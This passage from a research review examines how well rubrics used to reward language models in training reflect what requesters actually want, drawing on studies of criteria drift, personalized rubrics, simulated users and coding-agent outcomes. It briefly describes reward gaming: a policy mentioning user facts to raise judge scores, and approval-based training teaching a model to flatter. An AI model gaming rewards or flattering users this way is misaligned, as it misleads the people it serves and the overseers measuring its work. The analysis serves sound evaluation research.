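Some of the improvement in training could also come from how the tests score answers. In both RaR's experiment and Rubricon's, the model that supplied the rewards also graded the final test, although Rubricon's advantage over RRD remained when two other models graded the same responses. Longer answers could also raise scores because they have more chances to meet a criterion. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found almost no relation between length and HealthBench score,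 with correlations no larger than 0.08 in either direction. But average lengths in that study ranged only from 1,157 to 1,700 characters, so length could still matter when training makes responses nearly three times as long, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues.

A direct test would be to apply the editing method to a policy's answers before, during and after training on the same generated rubrics. If transfer falls as the policy improves, the starting level matters most. If transfer is low from the beginning but the expert score still rises, the policy is learning something that minimal edits miss. A developer with expert rubrics for about a hundred requests could run this test during an ordinary training run and stop training on the generated rubrics once the expert score stops rising.

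## How well the scores agree with the person who asked

Physicians who score health answers and annotators who pick the better of two replies did not write the requests, so they have to infer the requester's purpose from the same text that the rubric generator is given. They may have medical knowledge that the generator lacks, but they don't know the personal details that the requester left out. When a rubric agrees with their judgments, both may rest on the same guess about what the requester wanted.

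Outsiders don't guess users' preferences or satisfaction very well. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), Dong, Hu and Collier had models predict people's preferences from descriptions of them. The models' agreement with those people was low and inconsistent, and human third parties did about as well. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that outsiders rating users' satisfaction hardly agreed even with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.28.

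Knowing what the requester needs helps a grader judge whether a task succeeded. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for someone. In its tests, a simulated requester with full knowledge of the need separated successes from failures better than an outside judge model or two human annotators did, although that requester was itself a language model.

### What would count as direct evidence

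A requester can write the criteria, correct a generated list, or judge the responses. Comparing generated criteria with ones the requester wrote in advance shows whether the generator finds the requirements that person can put into words. Corrections can also reveal requirements the person recognizes on sight but wouldn't have listed. Only the person's judgment of a response can show that it met every criterion and still didn't help.

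In AdvancedIF, an example of the first kind of evidence, the same annotator wrote the request and its rubric. For RIFL, He and colleagues also measured how well their trained rubric generator reproduced human-written rubrics it had not been trained on. They used a language model to match the generated criteria to the human-written ones by meaning. Recall was the share of human-written criteria that the generator reproduced, as in *RubricBench*, and precision was the share of generated criteria that matched human-written ones.

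F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.639 before training to 0.790 after. If precision and recall were equal, a generator with the higher score would find about eight of ten human criteria and add about two of its own. He and colleagues report only F1, so the errors could be mostly omissions or mostly additions. F1 also weights all criteria equally, so missing the request to replace two hiking trails lowers the score as much as missing the one for underlined headers.

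These scores are high compared with those in *RubricBench*. The recall and unmatched shares reported there imply that none of the five methods had an F1 above about 0.40, while even the untrained generator here reached 0.639. Stricter matching probably explains some of the difference, because *RubricBench* did not count a vaguer version of a human criterion as a match.

The kind of request probably explains much of the rest. The paid annotators avoided ambiguous requests, whereas people with a real need have no reason to make theirs easy to grade. Many of the right criteria for the annotators' requests therefore restate something in the conversation, and a reviewer was likely to question any criterion that didn't.

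He et al. describe the same-author arrangement for the benchmark, but don't say whether it also applied to the rubrics used to test the generator. The 0.790 result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn how professional annotators break down explicit instructions, but it provides little evidence about ordinary requesters.

### Criteria that change after people see responses

Even a rubric written by the requester may later need to change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a model's outputs. Their tool, EvalGen, used GPT-4 to suggest criteria, which the participants could edit. The participants then marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their marks. Most participants used the task provided, extracting the names of entities from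 100 tweets.

Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. As they graded, however, their criteria changed, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns.

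The same words could also mean different things to different people. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. For the tweet tag "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same program, which checked for the # character, so it was right for only one of them. At the end, the participants rated whether the checks matched their grades on a seven-point scale. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with an average of 3.8.

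A rubric fixed before a response exists can't include a requirement that occurs to the requester only on reading a bad answer. This limits both RIFL, whose generator is given only the conversation, and *RubricBench*, whose annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the responses. Methods that compare sample responses can find some of these requirements, but a model decides which differences matter.

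Later criteria aren't always better, though. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realized it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. If a requester kept revising a rubric this way throughout training, the rubric could gradually stop penalizing the policy's most common faults. A reasonable compromise is to show the requester a few varied responses before training, let them revise the criteria, and keep the first version so that someone can question any standard that was lowered.

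### Rubrics that users write and revise

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of revision. Users write a rubric with a model's help, and the tool scores it against a rubric for rubrics, which covers whether the criteria fit the task, the levels are distinct and the wording is clear. Users then apply their rubric to a piece of writing, see why it got each score, and revise the criteria.

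In one experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics for advertising copy and student speeches. Those who used iRULER produced rubrics that scored 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for people who saw scores without explanations and 78.4 for people who got only general comments. In another, 48 people revised essays with a rubric the researchers supplied. The iRULER group improved its essays by 30.8 points, compared with 23.8 for the group with a read-only rubric and 16.2 for the general-comment group. The difference between the iRULER and read-only groups was not significant on this measure.

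Only six people wrote, applied and revised a rubric, averaging 1.9 rounds of revision. One noticed that the criterion for organization was also leading the tool to correct grammar, and narrowed it to structure. An outside rater couldn't make that kind of correction with confidence, because either reading of "organization" is sensible. Another participant found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time, so few people would go through this process for an everyday request.

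The participants were all real people, but the main measure of quality was GPT-4.1's scoring of the essays and rubrics. Two English tutors, also outside raters, checked a sample of 96 essays, and their total scores agreed closely with the model's (a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). Participants rated iRULER's feedback as highly helpful and correct. Bai and colleagues therefore have good evidence that people like working with such a rubric, but not that text with a higher score is closer to what its author wanted.

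### Rubrics from a person's history

Most requesters will never edit a rubric, so *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives one from what a person has already written. In its method, PARL, a model reads some of a user's past texts and proposes criteria that each describe one trait. PARL keeps a criterion only if those texts consistently meet it.

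Reinforcement learning then teaches the generator to write criteria that distinguish the user from imitators. If $y$ is a real text by the user, $y'$ is an imitation by a model, and $S$ is the average score on the rubric, the central part of the generator's reward is

$$\Gamma = \prod_{y'} \sigma\big(\kappa\,[S(y) - S(y')]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts each difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ sets how steep that conversion is. Because the terms are multiplied, a single convincing imitation can make the reward small.

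Qiu and colleagues tested PARL on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. The table shows the share of texts that met every criterion in the user's rubric, for the version of PARL that also rewards a high score for the real text.

| Task | User's own text (%) | Best imitation (%) | Model shown retrieved examples of the user's writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1 | 90.5 | 32.5 |
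| Reddit posts | 84.8 | 77.0 | 26.7 |
| News headlines | 83.2 | 81.4 | 46.8 |

The rubrics easily rejected the simpler imitations but only narrowly separated users' own reviews from the best ones. The comparison with imitations was essential, because when the researchers rewarded the generator only for criteria that the user's text met, nearly every review passed, no matter who or what had written it.

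A large Qwen3 model applied the criteria, no user judged any of the texts, and the user's own writing was the standard of success. That standard makes some sense for a review that should sound like its author, but less for a request for help. Someone who writes rambling emails may want a model to write short ones, and a person who asks for an explanation of blockchain usually can't write a good one. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) similarly object that this kind of test assumes a model can't produce anything better than the user did.

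Personal criteria also give a policy new ways to raise its score without improving its responses. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that several open-weight judges gave higher scores to responses that openly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". Human annotators and GPT-5.4 gave such mentions little weight. If a rubric for the grandparents' request included the grandmother's bookkeeping, a policy might learn to mention her old job without making the explanation easier for her. A better criterion would require the response to build on ideas she already knows.

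Simulated users remove the need to find real ones. In *PREFDISCO*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) generated personas with hidden preferences, such as how much jargon they want in a medical explanation. The model being tested could ask a simulated user up to five questions before responding. A judge model then graded how well the response satisfied each preference, and the total score weighted each grade by how much that preference mattered to the persona. In 29.0% of cases, a response that the model tried to personalize fit the persona worse than a generic one. The models asked only 1.42 questions on average.

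This design tests preferences that don't appear in the request, which AdvancedIF mostly leaves out. But a model generated both the preferences and the grading criteria. The human check was limited to whether certain attributes were relevant to a task, and the three annotators agreed only moderately.

| Method | Source of the criteria | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| iRULER | Real users, with a model's help | A model, with tutors checking some essays; users rated the feedback |
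| PARL | Real users' past writing | A model; no users |
| PrefDisco | Simulated preferences | A model; no users |

### When requesters judge the answers

Balepur and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They built MyScholarQA, which writes research reports adapted to the user. It infers a profile from papers the user selects, proposes ways to tailor the report, and carries out the ones the user approves. They recruited 21 computer scientists, who each brought three of their own questions and judged the results in 90-minute interviews.

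The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. They complained that some proposed changes were too narrow or strayed from the purpose of the question, and that some reports were too vague to be informative. The system had done well on the researchers' automatic measures, but those measures missed all nine of the most common problems.

They then tested whether four model judges could predict these reactions. For each output that someone disliked, they added two that the same person liked, one of them similar in style. The judges received the same context as the user, a definition of the aspect being judged, such as technical terminology, and six examples. None did significantly better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Here that answer is "satisfied", which would be right about two-thirds of the time.

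Naming the right aspect of quality was therefore not enough for these judges to predict whether it satisfied the person. A rubric more specific than "technical terminology" might have done better. The study is also small, covers one system, and used judges without special training for the task. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a judge who agrees closely with outside raters will agree as closely with the person who made the request.

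Coding agents offer much more data, because developers react to the results as they work. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) covers more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users of the coding agent OpenHands. Only a small fraction of users rated their sessions. Their satisfaction correlated only weakly with uploading code to a shared repository (0.117) and with saving a version of it (0.101). A developer might upload code despite being annoyed at having to fix it, or be pleased with an explanation that led to no code.

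Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, compared rubric features with what happened to the code. Their rubric has 24 features, including misunderstood intent and user frustration, and is the same for every request. The model o3 marked the features from the record of the agent's work and the user's next message, if there was one. One measure of success was the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged code:

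$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{agent's lines still in the final code}}{\text{all lines the agent added or changed}}$$

Only about 4% of roughly 152,000 pieces of work had this measure. When a user asked the agent to remove or undo something, the success rate was 13 percentage points lower. Such a request is a real correction from the requester, but its link with success is partly circular because undoing the work deletes the lines. Most other features had weaker and less consistent links with success than on benchmarks.

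Wang and colleagues also trained scoring models on benchmark results alone. These models did no better than chance at predicting which real pieces of work would succeed, with an AUC (the chance of scoring a success above a failure) of 0.45 to 0.48. Passing a benchmark's tests was apparently a poor guide to whether developers would keep the code. But developers who keep code aren't necessarily satisfied with it, because people also keep mediocre code when replacing it would take too long.

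People have also judged trained agents. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 participants each worked with one of three coding agents, including the researchers' own. But the researchers assigned the tasks, so participants could judge the conversation better than they could judge whether the agent had met a need. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses its acceptance score to measure how well agents meet explicit requirements and leaves agreement with real users for separate testing.

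None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, trained a policy on request-specific rubrics and then asked requesters to judge its answers to their own requests. In a fairly small experiment, a hundred people could each bring three requests they need answered and choose between unlabelled responses from the policy before and after training. If the choices were independent, these 300 comparisons would be enough to distinguish a 60% preference for the trained policy from an even split. Asking people what was missing from the response they rejected would also show whether the rubric had overlooked something in the request or something only they knew.

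### Should the requester have the last word?

Requesters have good reason to overrule an outsider about their own needs, but their approval is also an imperfect reward. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan may prefer praise to a warning that the plan will lose money, so training on approval could teach a model to flatter. Someone else might love an explanation that compares a blockchain to a bank vault and never find out that the comparison is wrong.

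People's expectations also affect their ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people complete three tasks with one of six models, after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated the model's ability. The quality of the work depended on the model they used, not on the description. Whether the model had met participants' expectations and how confident they felt working with it predicted how their impressions of it changed, but the quality of the work did not.

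People may still be able to recognize a good answer despite this result. Participants rated the model in general, and GPT-5 scored quality against a rubric. Its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.30, about the same as the raters with each other). Such a noisy measure could hide a real link between participants' ratings and quality, although it did detect differences between stronger and weaker models. At the least, the result is a reason to hide the model's name when requesters compare responses.

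A shared standard protects against some of these errors, but it can impose an expert's idea of a complete answer on someone who wanted two sentences. It seems better to divide the criteria by who can judge them. The requester can decide whether the length suits them, whether the words are familiar and what the answer is for. Whether the answer is true should be judged by an expert or checked against a trustworthy reference, and the developer can set safety limits that no requester can waive.

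With the weights from the grandparents' example, a judge that counts "ledger" as jargon would give a correct explanation based on a shared ledger 0.7. The same explanation would score 1.0 if the requester could say that the grandmother used a ledger every day. If correctness were mandatory, the mistaken bank vault explanation would get no reward, even if the whole family liked it.
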